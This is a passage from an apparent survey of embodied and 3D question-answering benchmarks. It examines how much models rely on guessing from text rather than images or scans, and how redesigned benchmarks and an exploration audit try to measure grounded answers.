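These results don't show how much of the rise in OpenEQA scores comes from using the images. A search found no blind OpenEQA score for any 2025 or 2026 model, though one may exist. The 2024 blind baseline of 33.5 is a poor substitute because newer language models know more about homes and may have seen OpenEQA's questions and answers, public since 2024, in training. The baseline prompt also told GPT-4 to guess, which Asadi and colleagues found can give a lower score than leaving out the images without telling the model. Testing a newer model blind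 would take 1,636 short text prompts and no simulator.

Text is still a strong cue in at least one new benchmark, set in multi-room houses, where four of the eight question types can largely be answered without images (Garg et al., 2026).

### A flawed dataset, a regular world or weak perception

Researchers have interpreted these results in three ways. Anand and colleagues emphasise biases in the dataset. Majumdar and colleagues think their blind scores suggest "a large degree of regularity in the world". In their example, GPT-4 guesses that a staircase railing is "brown", and many railings are brown. Wu and colleagues accept that EQA v1 has biases but stress that the agents were too weak to reach the evidence.

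These views are compatible, because bias and regularity explain why blind scores are high and weak agents explain why sighted scores are low. Either can make the gap between the two scores small.

Much of the high blind score on EQA v1 seems to come from the dataset. According to Thomason and colleagues, half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are "grey". Someone guessing from experience of real bathrooms would probably say "white", so a program has to learn "grey" from these particular houses, and the repeated questions make that easy. A direct test would be to give the questions to a language model that has never trained on EQA v1. If it scored far below 50%, the rest of the lookup's accuracy would come from the dataset rather than general knowledge. This test is still possible after the loss of SUNCG because it doesn't need the houses.

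Patterns learned from a training set don't explain GPT-4's question-only score of 33.5 on OpenEQA. The model had no training set to learn from, and the version in the study dates from 2023, before the benchmark came out. Its score must come mostly from general knowledge and lucky guesses. However, how predictable the answers are also depends on who wrote the questions. Like the crowd workers who wrote the VQA questions, the annotators could see the place they were asking about. Someone who hadn't seen it might write questions whose answers are harder to guess.

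Weak perception and navigation clearly contributed to the 2018 results. NMC's accuracy was nine points lower when it started 50 steps from the target than when it started 10 steps away, and starting distance wouldn't matter if the dataset were the only cause. Frames from the correct route also raised accuracy above the blind level on the same questions. On OpenEQA, scores on recorded tours have risen from 49.6 to about 77 with the same questions, which also suggests the dataset wasn't the only cause. A new blind score would show how much of that rise comes from better vision.

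Even when most objects are typical, an agent has to notice the exceptions. *From Indoor to Open World* (2026) describes a model that was shown a miniature room and asked for the length of the bed. The bed was 0.75 metres long, but the model reasoned from "common furniture dimensions" and got it wrong. This is a single case, and a picture of a miniature room may contain few clues to its scale, while an agent that could walk up to the bed would have more.

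## Embodied and 3D benchmarks rebuilt so that guessing fails

Researchers have tried three ways to rebuild benchmarks so that guessing fails. They ask the same question in two places where the answers differ, delete the questions that a blind model gets right, or add questions that the model should decline or correct. Each change exposes some ungrounded answers and misses others.

### Balanced pairs in Minecraft

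The cobweb question comes from PQB-EQA, the benchmark that Shelton and colleagues built in Minecraft. PQB stands for "per-question balanced". The benchmark has 212 questions, each paired with two worlds, for a total of 424 items. Each item is a question, a world and an answer.

Most of the questions began in games between pairs of experienced players. In one game, the questioner had to find out whether a task, such as dyeing a sheep orange, was possible in a world that only the other player could see. The questioner lost points for saying "sheep" or "orange" too early, so they asked about flowers and animals instead. Hiding the world from the questioner avoids a problem with VQA and OpenEQA, whose question writers could see the place and tended to ask about things in it.

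The researchers then looked for two worlds in which each question had different answers, partly by searching the game's save files. The two answers became the multiple-choice options. They gave GPT-4o the questions alone, and then with screenshots from people who had played through the worlds to find the answers:

| Model | Yes/no questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4o | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
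| GPT-4o with screenshots | 79.6% | 86.1% | 82.7% |

The blind score was almost certain in advance, because any blind model scores about 50% on balanced pairs. The sighted score is more informative. If half of GPT-4o's guesses were right, it must have used the screenshots to answer at least 65% of the questions.

However, GPT-4o did not have to search for the evidence itself, because the people who recorded the screenshots knew the question and kept moving until they could answer it. Shelton and colleagues compare their 32-point gap between blind and sighted scores with the 6.3-point gap in OpenEQA's active setting. But in OpenEQA an automatic explorer gathered the frames without regard to the question, so part of the difference may come from the better views in Shelton and colleagues' screenshots.

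People took 278.8 actions on average to answer a question, but the log counts a held key again every twentieth of a second, so this could mean holding one key for 14 seconds. Only three recordings involved no action, so an agent would usually have to move to find the answer. The paper does not test an agent that chooses its own actions, leaving that to future work.

Some questions need little searching. One asks what the environment looks like, and its options describe an icy place with a polar bear and a sandy one with cacti, so the first screenshot is probably enough to answer it. Testing newer models on the same screenshots would be cheap, since all of the paper's GPT-4o experiments cost $1.49 in total.

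### Blind training on questions about 3D rooms

In some related benchmarks, the model receives a 3D scan of a room, often as a point cloud, which is a set of coloured points with positions. Language models that can use such scans are called 3D large language models. In SQA3D, a popular test for them, the model reads a description of where someone is standing and what they are facing, then answers a question such as what is on their right. The model doesn't move, so this is closer to the episodic-memory setting than to the active one.

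In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scans matter by "blind fine-tuning", which trains a model on the text of the questions and answers without the scans. On SQA3D, the blind version of the model LEO scored 50.6%, close to the ordinary version's 52.2% and above two other models that received scans. On ScanQA, blind LEO beat the ordinary version, 33.0% to 32.3%.

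Blind training did not match the scores of every model that observed the scene. Chat-Scene scored 57.2% with scans and 51.4% without them. GPT4Scene, which works from video frames, scored highest at 63.3%.

Ma and colleagues also tested the sighted LEO directly, which matters because a blind model's success does not prove that the sighted model guesses. LEO's score fell only from 52.2% to 46.7% when they shuffled its 3D input, and to 43.3% when they removed it. In *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the advantage of point clouds over other inputs is unclear and that existing 3D benchmarks can't measure it fairly.

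### Real-3DQA, and the problem with its filter

Ma and colleagues built Real-3DQA by deleting questions from SQA3D. They trained sighted and blind versions of three models and deleted a question if both versions of any one model got it right. They also deleted questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. This left 1,485 of 3,519 questions. GPT-4o-mini accounted for only 112 of the deletions, which again suggests that prompting a model finds far fewer guessable questions than training one does.

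One deleted question asks which instrument in front of the observer is ebony and ivory. The scores on what remained were much lower:

| Model | Used in the filter? | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | Yes | 49.6% | 10.4% |
| LEO | Yes | 52.2% | 19.1% |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 57.2% | 22.1% |
| Chat-3D v2 | No | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT4Scene | No | 63.3% | 36.9% |

These drops are hard to interpret because the filter also deletes questions that a model answered by looking. If a blind model can guess "piano", the filter deletes the question even if a sighted model saw the piano.

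The filter also lowers the scores of the models used in it, even if they never guess. Suppose a sighted model uses what it observes on every question and is right on 60% of them, while its blind version is right on 50%, independently of the sighted one. Both are right on 30%. After the filter deletes those questions, the sighted model is right on 30 of every 70 that remain, or 43%. Deleting every question the blind version gets right, whether or not the sighted one does, would keep the sighted model's score at 60%, because it would be right on 30 of every 50 remaining questions.

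The filter didn't use answers from Chat-3D v2 or GPT4Scene, so they can't have lost points in this way. Their scores still fell by 38 and 26 points, which is better evidence that models had relied on guessable questions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because deleting easy questions lowers any model's score, and questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer by looking. Pianos and windows, for example, are large and distinctive.

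### Turning the observer around

Ma and colleagues added a test that does not depend on the filter. They keep the question and the room the same but turn the observer. Suppose the observer is facing a bed, with a door on the left and a window on the right. The answer to "What can I see on my left?" is "door". After the observer turns 90° to the right, the bed is on their left, so the answer becomes "bed". After a 180° turn from the starting position, it is "window".

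The researchers had a language model write the rotated versions, and experts checked them. They kept 750 questions that had a valid answer in all four directions. If P_k is the percentage of these questions for which a model gets at least k of the four versions right, the viewpoint-rotation score is

VRS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4

GPT4Scene, the best of the five models, got at least one version right for 55.5% of the questions, at least two for 14.3%, at least three for 2.5% and all four for 0.5%. Its VRS is the average of these figures, 18.2%. The other models scored between 6.6% and 14.3%.

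The VRS is mathematically identical to ordinary accuracy, the share of all 3,000 answers that were right, although Ma and colleagues describe it as stricter. If three of a question's four versions are answered correctly, the question counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃, so it adds three quarters to the total, just as it would to average accuracy.

The separate percentages are more useful. If a model had an 18.2% chance of being right on each version, regardless of how it did on the other three, the four percentages would be 55.2%, 15.4%, 2.1% and 0.1%, almost exactly GPT4Scene's results. So low accuracy alone would produce the steep fall from 55.5% to 0.5%. But a model that had worked out the layout of a room should tend to get several directions right together, and GPT4Scene's results show little sign of that.

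The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy. Real rooms often have several things on the observer's left, but the reference answer usually names one. A human score on the rotated questions would show how much this matters, but the paper does not report one.

### Training on what a blind model can't guess

Ma and colleagues also tried to make models use the scans more. Their training method gives each word of the correct answer a weight:

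w = log p_blind(word | text) / log p_current(word | text)

The numerator grows as a blind model gives the correct word a lower probability, and the denominator grows as the model in training does the same. Suppose the model in training gives the correct word a probability of 0.5. If the blind model gives it 0.9, the weight is 0.15. If the blind model gives it only 0.1, the weight is 3.3, about 22 times as large.

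On Real-3DQA, this raised LEO from 19.1% to 29.3% and Chat-Scene from 22.1% to 33.9%. The models also attended more to the 3D part of their input. But their scores on the full SQA3D test fell from 52.2% to 48.2% for LEO and from 57.2% to 48.9% for Chat-Scene.

The paper attributes the fall to lost shortcuts. A blind model had correctly answered 413 of the 591 questions that Chat-Scene newly missed. Losing shortcuts explains why Chat-Scene stopped guessing those answers, but it should still have been able to find them in the scene. The published totals imply that its accuracy on the deleted questions fell from about 83% to 60%. If the model had only become better at interpreting rooms, it should still recognise objects such as the piano.

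Some of the retrained model's gain on Real-3DQA may come from avoiding the usual answers, as on VQA-CP, because the filter deletes many questions whose usual answer is correct. Shuffling the model's 3D input would test this. If the model had learned to use the scan, shuffling should remove most of the gain.

### Asking about a unicorn

Balanced pairs and filtering both assume that every question has an answer. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* drops this assumption. It showed three models a room with a table but no unicorn, and asked what colour the unicorn on the table was. GPT4Scene and Chat-Scene answered "white" and 3D-LLM answered "pink", although the first two had correctly said "no" when asked whether a unicorn was there.

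The study's benchmark, UNICORNS, has 11,387 questions about 557 scans of real rooms. It sorts them by how the scan bears on the question:

| State of the evidence | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate | The colour of the only chair | The answer |
| Ambiguous | Where the window is, in a room with two | Ask which one, or list both |
| Unobserved | What is in the building next door | Say that the scan can't show this |
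| Contradicted | What is next to the purple table, when the table is brown | Reject or correct the premise |

To pass, a response must do what the last column requires and make no unsupported claims about the scene. For example, a model asked about the building next door correctly replied that it could see only the scanned room, but failed because it added that there was no building next door. The response would have passed if the only requirement had been to express uncertainty.

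Three language models judge each response by majority vote. People checked 480 of the responses, and their verdicts matched the vote 95% of the time.

The test set has equal numbers of answerable questions and "challenge" questions from the other three groups. Among models not trained on the benchmark, GPT4Scene did best, with 61.22% on answerable questions and 40.94% on challenge questions. SceneCOT came close on challenge questions, with 39.09%, but scored only 30.80% on answerable ones. A model can do fairly well on challenge questions by rarely giving a definite answer, so both scores are necessary.

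Two of the three models do better on similar questions than the unicorn example suggests. On questions about more plausible absent objects, such as a bag, GPT4Scene passed 79.6% of the time, Chat-Scene 66.8%, and 3D-LLM only 3.1%. GPT4Scene did worst on ambiguous questions, where it passed about 8% of the time.

### What training on UNICORNS improved

Ordinary training on a fifth of the benchmark's training questions raised SceneCOT from 39.1% to 68.6% on challenge questions and from 30.8% to 79.2% on answerable ones. The study's own method, HORN, has the model write six responses to each question and rewards those that handle the evidence correctly, while continuing to train it on answerable questions. HORN then raised the challenge score to 75.1% and left the answerable score almost unchanged at 79.3%. Without the continued training on answerable questions, the answerable score fell to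 68.5%. GPT4Scene gained much less on challenge questions, ending at 44.2%.

The study then removed the scans and gave the trained models only the questions. The models still passed about 33% of challenge questions and 45% of answerable ones. So the scans mattered a great deal, but the wording alone was often enough. For example, a reader can work out without a scan that a question about the building next door is unanswerable, or that a refrigerator won't fit in a microwave.

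Results by question type also suggest that some of the improvement came from the wording of the questions. On questions about things beyond the scan, SceneCOT with HORN rose from 19% to 95%. On questions that gave an object a wrong attribute, such as colour, which usually require looking, it rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%.

When the scene is edited but the question stays the same, the wording can't help the model tell the two versions apart. If one of two chairs is removed, the correct response changes from asking which chair the user means to giving the remaining chair's colour. SceneCOT got both versions right in 41.8% of pairs after ordinary training and 70.3% with HORN. The study reports 1,820 pairs, but every score calculated over the full set is a multiple of 1/91, so the results probably come from 91 distinct pairs. The improvement is still large for a sample of that size, but smaller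 differences in the same test may be due to chance.

A whole-room scan also gives the model more information than an embodied agent would normally have. The study therefore kept only the points visible to virtual cameras, about half of the total, and worked out the correct answers again. HORN's overall score fell from 77.2% to 55.2%.

### Questions a robot should decline

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, ran a similar test with camera frames. They first had 50 people watch tours of homes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% couldn't be answered from the tour. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, adds 1,636 such questions to the 1,636 in OpenEQA. The table gives the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, and people correctly declined to answer:

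| Why the question has no answer | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing | Who put the vase there | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| It requires physical action | What is inside a closed box | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The premise is false | The material of an absent teddy bear | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| It is a matter of taste | Whether a painting is beautiful | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several | 4.4% | 88.6% |
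| All | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

The overall score combines different faults, and not all of them are ungrounded answers. For example, a model that calls a painting beautiful may well have looked at it. The missing-evidence and false-premise rows are more relevant to ungrounded answers, and Gemini's scores on them differ by 47 points.

Telling a model that it may decline to answer does little to help it distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. A short instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the model also declined many more answerable questions, and its accuracy at telling the two kinds apart stayed near 60%. A longer instruction made one exploring agent decline 99.5% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy was 49.7%, which is what it would get by declining everything.

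Training gave much better results, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at this to 86.5%, but the images contributed almost nothing. The model scored 85.9% with randomised images and 86.5% when trained on text alone. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies also reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" were strong clues that a question had no answer.

This can happen because each unanswerable question in AbstainEQA is worded differently from its answerable partner, so a model can learn which wordings to decline. Wu and colleagues show that the same question can be answerable in one place and not in another. Building the whole benchmark from such cases would make the wording useless as a clue.

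### Unanswerable questions for agents that explore

*Vision to Geometry* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEER-Bench, in which agents choose their own movements through simulated homes and receive several questions in a row about each home. In the main test, two of every five questions are unanswerable because they name an absent object, an absent room, the wrong location or the wrong attribute.

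Some questions about absent objects use objects from other homes in the benchmark. For example, the question of where the user set up the Christmas tree appears for both a home that has a tree and a home that doesn't, so the agent can't tell from the wording which home it is in.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GraphEQA, exploring | 19.8 |
| Explore-Mem, exploring | 22.1 |
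| Qwen3-14B, blind | 26.0 |
| GPT-5, blind | 26.6 |
| 3D-Mem, exploring | 31.2 |
| PredEQA, exploring | 33.5 |
| 3DSPMR, exploring | 48.8 |

Two of the exploring agents scored below both blind models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 may have beaten them partly because it is a stronger language model than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which the agents used, but the much smaller Qwen3-14B also beat them.

An agent that declined every question could score up to 40, more than every method in the table except 3DSPMR. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, like those in UNICORNS, would reveal such an agent. The benchmark also counts reaching the step limit as judging the question unanswerable, so an agent can get credit for wandering until it runs out of steps, without establishing that anything is missing.

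3DSPMR, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, records which parts of each room its camera has covered and does not accept that an object is absent until it has covered enough of the places where the object might be. Without this check and a related aid to exploration, it scored 39.1. Coverage doesn't guarantee that the model noticed the object, but the check stops an agent from concluding that there is no kettle in the kitchen before it has looked there.

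### Faults that each design catches

The designs differ most in how they treat a model that has learned one specific bad habit:

| Habit | Balanced pairs | Filtered questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the usual answer without looking | Caught, with a known limit of about 50% | Caught if the filter's blind models learned the same pattern | Caught when the right response is to decline or correct the premise |
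| Accepting a false premise | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Declining because of the wording | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the same wording is answerable elsewhere |
| Stopping before reaching the evidence | Missed when people supply the frames | Missed, because the model gets the whole scan | Caught only if the agent does its own exploring |

Filtering looks weakest in this table, but it works on an existing benchmark, whereas balanced pairs require someone to find or build a second place for every question. PQB-EQA has 212 distinct questions, compared with 1,485 in Real-3DQA.

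A benchmark could also combine balanced pairs with unanswerable questions. For example, it could ask where the Christmas tree is in three homes, with the tree by the fireplace in one, by the stairs in another and absent from the third. A blind model that always gave the same response would be right in at most one home, even if it declined to answer because of the question's wording. An agent that explored for itself would have to search the third home before it could justify saying that there was no tree.

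## An audit of what agents saw before they answered

To find out whether an agent searched a home before it answered, researchers have to record where it went and what its camera showed. Garg and colleagues did this in *Answering Without Arriving* (November 2026). They asked one model the same questions under several conditions that varied what it could see, and logged the agent's route as well as its answers.

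In one of their pilot runs, the agent took eight actions without leaving its starting spot, 4.6 metres from the object it was looking for. It then correctly answered "no" when asked whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen. In a second run, the simulator moved the agent along a planned route of 10.75 metres and gave the model the frame listed as evidence for the answer. The model again answered "no". Toilets are so rare in kitchens that neither answer shows whether the model needed the frame.

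### Questions tied to frames

The houses come from ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished homes for a simulator. Each of the 200 test episodes has a starting point, a target object that isn't visible from there, and a reference route to the target. The routes average 6.6 metres in the shortest quarter of the episodes and 22.9 metres in the longest.

As the camera follows the route, the simulator logs which objects are visible in each frame. A program takes up to six of these frames and uses their log to fill in question templates, four per episode and 800 in all. It stores each question with two to four answer options and a list of the frames that should support the correct answer. Random guessing would get 33.0% of the questions right. There are eight types:

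| Type | What a question might ask |
|---|---|
| Existence | Which of four objects the robot saw in the bathroom |
| Room identification | In which room it saw a bed |
| Persistence | In how many rooms it saw a painting |
| Counting | How many chairs it saw in the kitchen |
| Global count | How many electronic objects it saw in the whole house |
| Rooms visited | How many different rooms it entered |
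| Order | Whether it saw a sink before or after a houseplant |
| Presence-change | Whether a statue came into view and later left it |

### From the answer options to the reference route

The main conditions all use Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters:

| Condition | What the model receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The answer options without the question | 39.0% |
| Blind | The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
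| Exploring | The question, the options and a sample of frames from its own run | 45.5% |
| Supplied frames | The question, the options and the stored frames listed with the question | 58.5% |
| Replay | The question, the options and the same frames, rendered again along the reference route | 57.4% |

In the exploring condition, the model is given the current frame and the type of object it is looking for. It can move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, or end the run. While it explores, it has no record of earlier frames or actions. The run also ends if the model uses three times as many actions as the reference route or takes eight actions in a row without changing position. The model then gets an evenly spaced sample of its frames, six by default, and must pick an option.

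In replay, the simulator carries out every action on the reference route, but the model receives only the frames listed with the question, as it does with supplied frames. Replay therefore confirms that an agent could walk the route and film the evidence, but doesn't test whether a model that received every frame from the route could pick out the relevant ones.

### No target reached in 200 episodes

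An agent counts as reaching its target if it gets within 1.5 metres and the object fills at least 0.5% of the picture. The exploring agent never reached its target. It averaged 12 actions and 1.03 metres of travel per episode. The eight-action rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes, and the other 28 ended with the target out of view.

It still answered 364 of the 800 questions correctly, one more than the blind model. When given frames, the same model answered 468 correctly. Garg and colleagues conclude that the missing accuracy "lies in evidence never gathered".

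That is mostly right, but the comparison changes two things. The supplied frames come from a better route, and a program selected them for the question. Giving the model six evenly spaced frames from the reference route, chosen without regard to the question, would separate the two effects. The audit did not test this, so the 13-point gap reflects the combined benefit of the better route and the frame selection.

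A second agent navigated even worse. It also reached no target, and it travelled 0.46 metres on average. This agent used MomaGraph-R1, a model that *MomaGraph* (2025) introduced for planning household tasks. MomaGraph-R1 first describes each picture as a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, and then chooses an action.

This agent could answer only after declaring itself done, which it did in 32 episodes. It answered 128 questions and got 54 right, which is 42.2% of the questions it answered but 6.8% of all 800. Its overall score is far below the first agent's 45.5% mainly because it could not answer when it got stuck. Its answer prompt also stated that it had reached the target's room and was looking at the target, although the target was out of view in all 32 episodes.

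### Equal totals from different answers

The table below compares the exploring agent with the blind model on each type of question. The chance rates come from *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 800 questions. The last column gives the exploring agent's correct answers minus the blind model's.

| Type | Questions | Chance | Blind | Exploring | Supplied frames | Difference in correct answers |
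|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 113 | 25.1% | 57.5% | 40.7% | 73.5% | −19 |
| Room identification | 80 | 28.2% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 66.2% | −15 |
| Global count | 120 | 28.6% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.0% | −7 |
| Persistence | 131 | 30.0% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 0 |
| Counting | 65 | 28.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 50.8% | +1 |
| Rooms visited | 116 | 28.9% | 28.4% | 32.8% | 67.2% | +5 |
| Order | 73 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 74.0% | +10 |
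| Presence-change | 102 | 50.0% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 40.2% | +26 |

The losses add up to 41 questions and the gains to 42, so only one of the two was right on at least 83 questions. The true number is probably higher, because gains and losses can also cancel within a type. The smaller differences in the table could be chance, but those for existence, room identification and presence-change are probably too large to be chance.

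The agent's own frames may have led it to wrong answers on questions about existence and room identification. Suppose a question asks what the robot saw in the bathroom, and the options are a desk lamp, a plunger, a statue and a pencil. A model with no pictures can pick the plunger because plungers belong in bathrooms, but a model whose only pictures show a desk lamp in a bedroom may pick the lamp. Irrelevant frames similarly lowered the accuracy of the 2018 agents.

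Another possible reason is that the blind model had a clue that the exploring agent lacked. Its prompt named the room that contains the target, for example "Room: Bathroom". The label identifies one room on the reference route, which could help the model choose between rooms. But Garg and colleagues found that in some responses the blind model treated the label as the robot's location and declined to answer about any other room. The 45.4% is therefore not a pure question-only score, and without a run that omits the label, nobody knows whether the label raised or lowered it.

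The presence-change questions showed the opposite pattern. Each has two options, so random guessing would get about 51 of the 102 right. The blind model got 37 and the exploring agent got 63, so about half of the gap between them comes from the blind model scoring below chance.

The exploring agent's advantage over a coin flip may come from its first frame. The agent starts where the reference route starts, so its first frame shows what the reference camera saw first. An object in that frame has usually gone from view by the time the route ends in another room, and it appeared before anything that comes into view later. The first frame therefore helps with presence-change and order questions, the two types on which exploring gained most. The audit doesn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, the agent answered some questions from what it saw, even though its total score matches the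 blind model's. Giving the agent frames from another episode would show how many of its answers depend on its own frames.

### Which questions a model can answer from text

Garg and colleagues flag four question types, with 397 questions in total, as largely answerable from text: existence, room identification, persistence and order. For the first three, the blind scores are about twice the chance rate or more. The evidence for order is weak. It comes from the options-only condition, where the model chose between "before" and "after" without seeing the question and was right 60.3% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well on the 73 order questions about one time in twenty. When the model could also read the question, its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

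The companion study suggests that counting belongs on the list more than order does. Garg and colleagues trained a model on questions from 5,000 other episodes and tested it with only the question and the options. It answered between 80% and 86% of questions correctly on existence, room identification and persistence, and 66.2% on counting, but only 54.1% on order. The model got 83.1% on room identification without a room label, so the label isn't necessary for guessing well on that type, at least after training.

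Overall, the trained question-only model scored 64.8%, more than Qwen3-VL-4B did with the supplied frames. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) answered every question with the most common training-set answer for its type. Even this much simpler method scored 49.4%, more than the exploring agent. For counting questions, that answer is "2", which is right 63.1% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-4B scored 50.8% with the frames.

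A model can thus score far above the audit's blind score of 45.4% without looking. The finding that the exploring agent gathered little still holds, but a higher score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily show that an agent used what it saw, since it could score 60% without a camera.

### When the supplied frames omit the deciding view

One flaw that Garg and colleagues found in their own test affects the presence-change questions. Their example is a seven-frame training episode in a bedroom. The bed is visible in frames 0 and 1. The robot then turns further left, and the bed is out of view in frames 2 to 6. The question is whether a bed was visible and later gone, and the correct answer is "yes".

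The program selects the first and last frames in which the object is visible as the supporting frames. Here, those are frames 0 and 1, which both show the bed. The model gets no later frame, so it can't determine that the bed left the view. If it interprets the two frames correctly, it will answer "no" because the bed is still visible in the second, and the scoring will count that answer as a mistake.

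This probably explains why the model scored 40.2% with supplied frames and 39.6% in replay, both below the 50% expected by chance. The exploring agent's 61.8% doesn't depend on the listed frames, so the comparison is biased towards exploring for this type. To fix this, the program only has to add a frame from after the object has gone.

### Counting the pictures

The other flaw is that a model can answer questions about how many rooms the robot entered by counting frames. If the reference route goes from a kitchen through a bedroom to a bathroom, and the program lists one frame from each room, the model could correctly answer "three" even if all three frames were black.

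In 69 of the 116 rooms-visited questions, the number of listed frames equals the number of rooms. A rule that counts the frames would therefore score 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 67.2% with supplied frames, about eight points more than the counting rule. Garg and colleagues warn against treating those eight points as the contribution of vision, because the model could combine the count with other cues.

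Their published counts show that the warning is justified. There are never more frames than rooms, so the number of frames is also a lower limit on the answer. In one example record from the audit, the question has three frames and the answer is four, so counting the frames gives the wrong answer. Among all the questions with three frames, the answer is four in 24 cases and three in only 18. A better rule is to answer "two" for one or two frames and "four" for three or four. This rule is right on 81 questions, or 69.8%, which is more than the model scored when given the frames. The rule has an advantage because it was fitted to the test answers, but it shows that the model's score on this question type could come entirely from the number of frames.

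The main result doesn't depend on either flaw. Removing the presence-change and rooms-visited questions leaves 582, of which the model answered 60.0% correctly with supplied frames, 50.3% when blind and 45.2% after exploring. The gap between supplied frames and exploring grows slightly, to 14.8 points. But the exploring agent is now five points behind the blind model, so the near-perfect match between their totals was partly a coincidence.

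### Questions about somebody else's route

All of the questions are about the reference route, which the exploring agent may never have taken. If the reference camera passed a houseplant and then a sink, the answer scored as correct is that the sink came second, even if the agent passed them in the opposite order. The problem is worst for questions about the number of rooms visited, where the answer scored as correct is always two, three or four. An agent that never left its first room should answer "one", which would always be scored as wrong.

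Garg and colleagues keep these questions because the score is the outcome a deployed system would produce. That is a fair reason for questions about the house, such as how many chairs are in the kitchen, but it is less convincing for questions about what the robot itself saw or did. On those questions, a grounded answer can lose points that a lucky guess would earn.

The reference answers reflect only the six frames that the program sampled, so even an agent that followed the reference route perfectly would disagree with some of them. Pandey and colleagues wrote fixed rules for answering each type of question from the simulator's records. The rules gave the reference answer 97.5% of the time when they used the records of the six sampled frames, but only 80.4% of the time when they used the records of nearly the whole route, partly because the extra frames contain more objects and earlier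 sightings.

People also struggle with the global-count questions. In the companion study, four annotators watched whole episodes, and their majority answer was right 31.2% of the time, barely above chance. It is therefore hard to conclude much about a model from a score of 30.0% on these questions.

### One small model, small pictures and an early stop

The stopping rule penalises looking around because only a change of position counts as progress. An agent that turned 45 degrees eight times would see the whole room and then be stopped before it could go anywhere. Half of the exploring runs ended within nine actions. Some of those agents may have been surveying the room rather than stuck, although a model with no record of its earlier actions might also just turn back and forth.

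The pictures are only 256 pixels on a side, which limits accuracy even when the model receives the right ones. Pandey and colleagues asked MomaGraph-R1 to list the objects in 300 test frames. It found 42.2% of the visible object types at this size and 54.5% with the same views rendered at 512 pixels. Enlarging the original pictures, which adds no detail, produced about half of the improvement, so the model seems to handle small pictures badly even apart from the missing detail.

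Each condition also ran only once. When the researchers in the companion study evaluated the same trained model twice, 9 to 12 of its 800 answers changed between right and wrong. That variation makes a lead of one question meaningless, but it is far too small to explain the gap of more than 100 questions between the exploring and supplied-frames conditions.

The audit's most important limitation is its model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which is one of the smaller models in its family. The largest has 235 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Model size made little difference to answering in the companion study, where the best of several larger models scored 61.1% with the supplied frames, but the choice of model matters much more for navigation.

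*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on following written directions through scanned homes. With only basic moves, a different 4-billion-parameter model reached the destination in 5% of 100 episodes, compared with 43% when it could choose between suggested points to walk to. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, reached it in 82% to 83% of episodes with the basic moves alone. Failure to arrive is thus typical of small models with simple controls, but not of the best current agents.

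Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, ran a similar set of conditions on 23 models. Their benchmark has 994 questions about distances and directions in real rooms. A model starts from one photograph and can take up to 40 steps between the places where other photographs were taken. For comparison, each model also answered from a random walk and from the shortest route that shows all the evidence. These are four of the models, with scores out of 100:

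| Model | Blind | Own exploration | Random walk | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 68.7 | 61.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9 | 40.3 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 31.2 | 56.9 | 73.4 |

The top two models score far above their blind level when they explore, so they don't show the pattern in the audit. GPT-6 Luna matches it almost exactly, with blind and exploring scores less than a point apart and a gain of 27 points from the best route. But here too, the similar scores have different causes. After exploring, Luna declined to answer more than a quarter of the answerable questions, which earned no points, and scored 55.3 on the rest. An agent that declines to answer because it hasn't found the evidence can therefore get the same score as a model that guesses.

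### Finding evidence, keeping it and using it

The audit separates failures to gather evidence from failures to use it. If the model answers incorrectly after exploring but correctly when given the right frames, it probably never captured those frames while exploring. If it answers incorrectly even with the right frames, better navigation wouldn't have helped.

The audit can't tell whether a system failed to keep the evidence or kept it but failed to find and use it. The exploring agent answers from a sample of its frames. If it gets a question wrong, the sampling may have dropped the deciding frame, or the model may have had the frame and ignored it. Tests with supplied frames don't distinguish these cases, because the experimenter has already stored and retrieved the frames for the model. Garg and colleagues say that distinguishing them would require comparing different kinds of memory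 on the same observed route.

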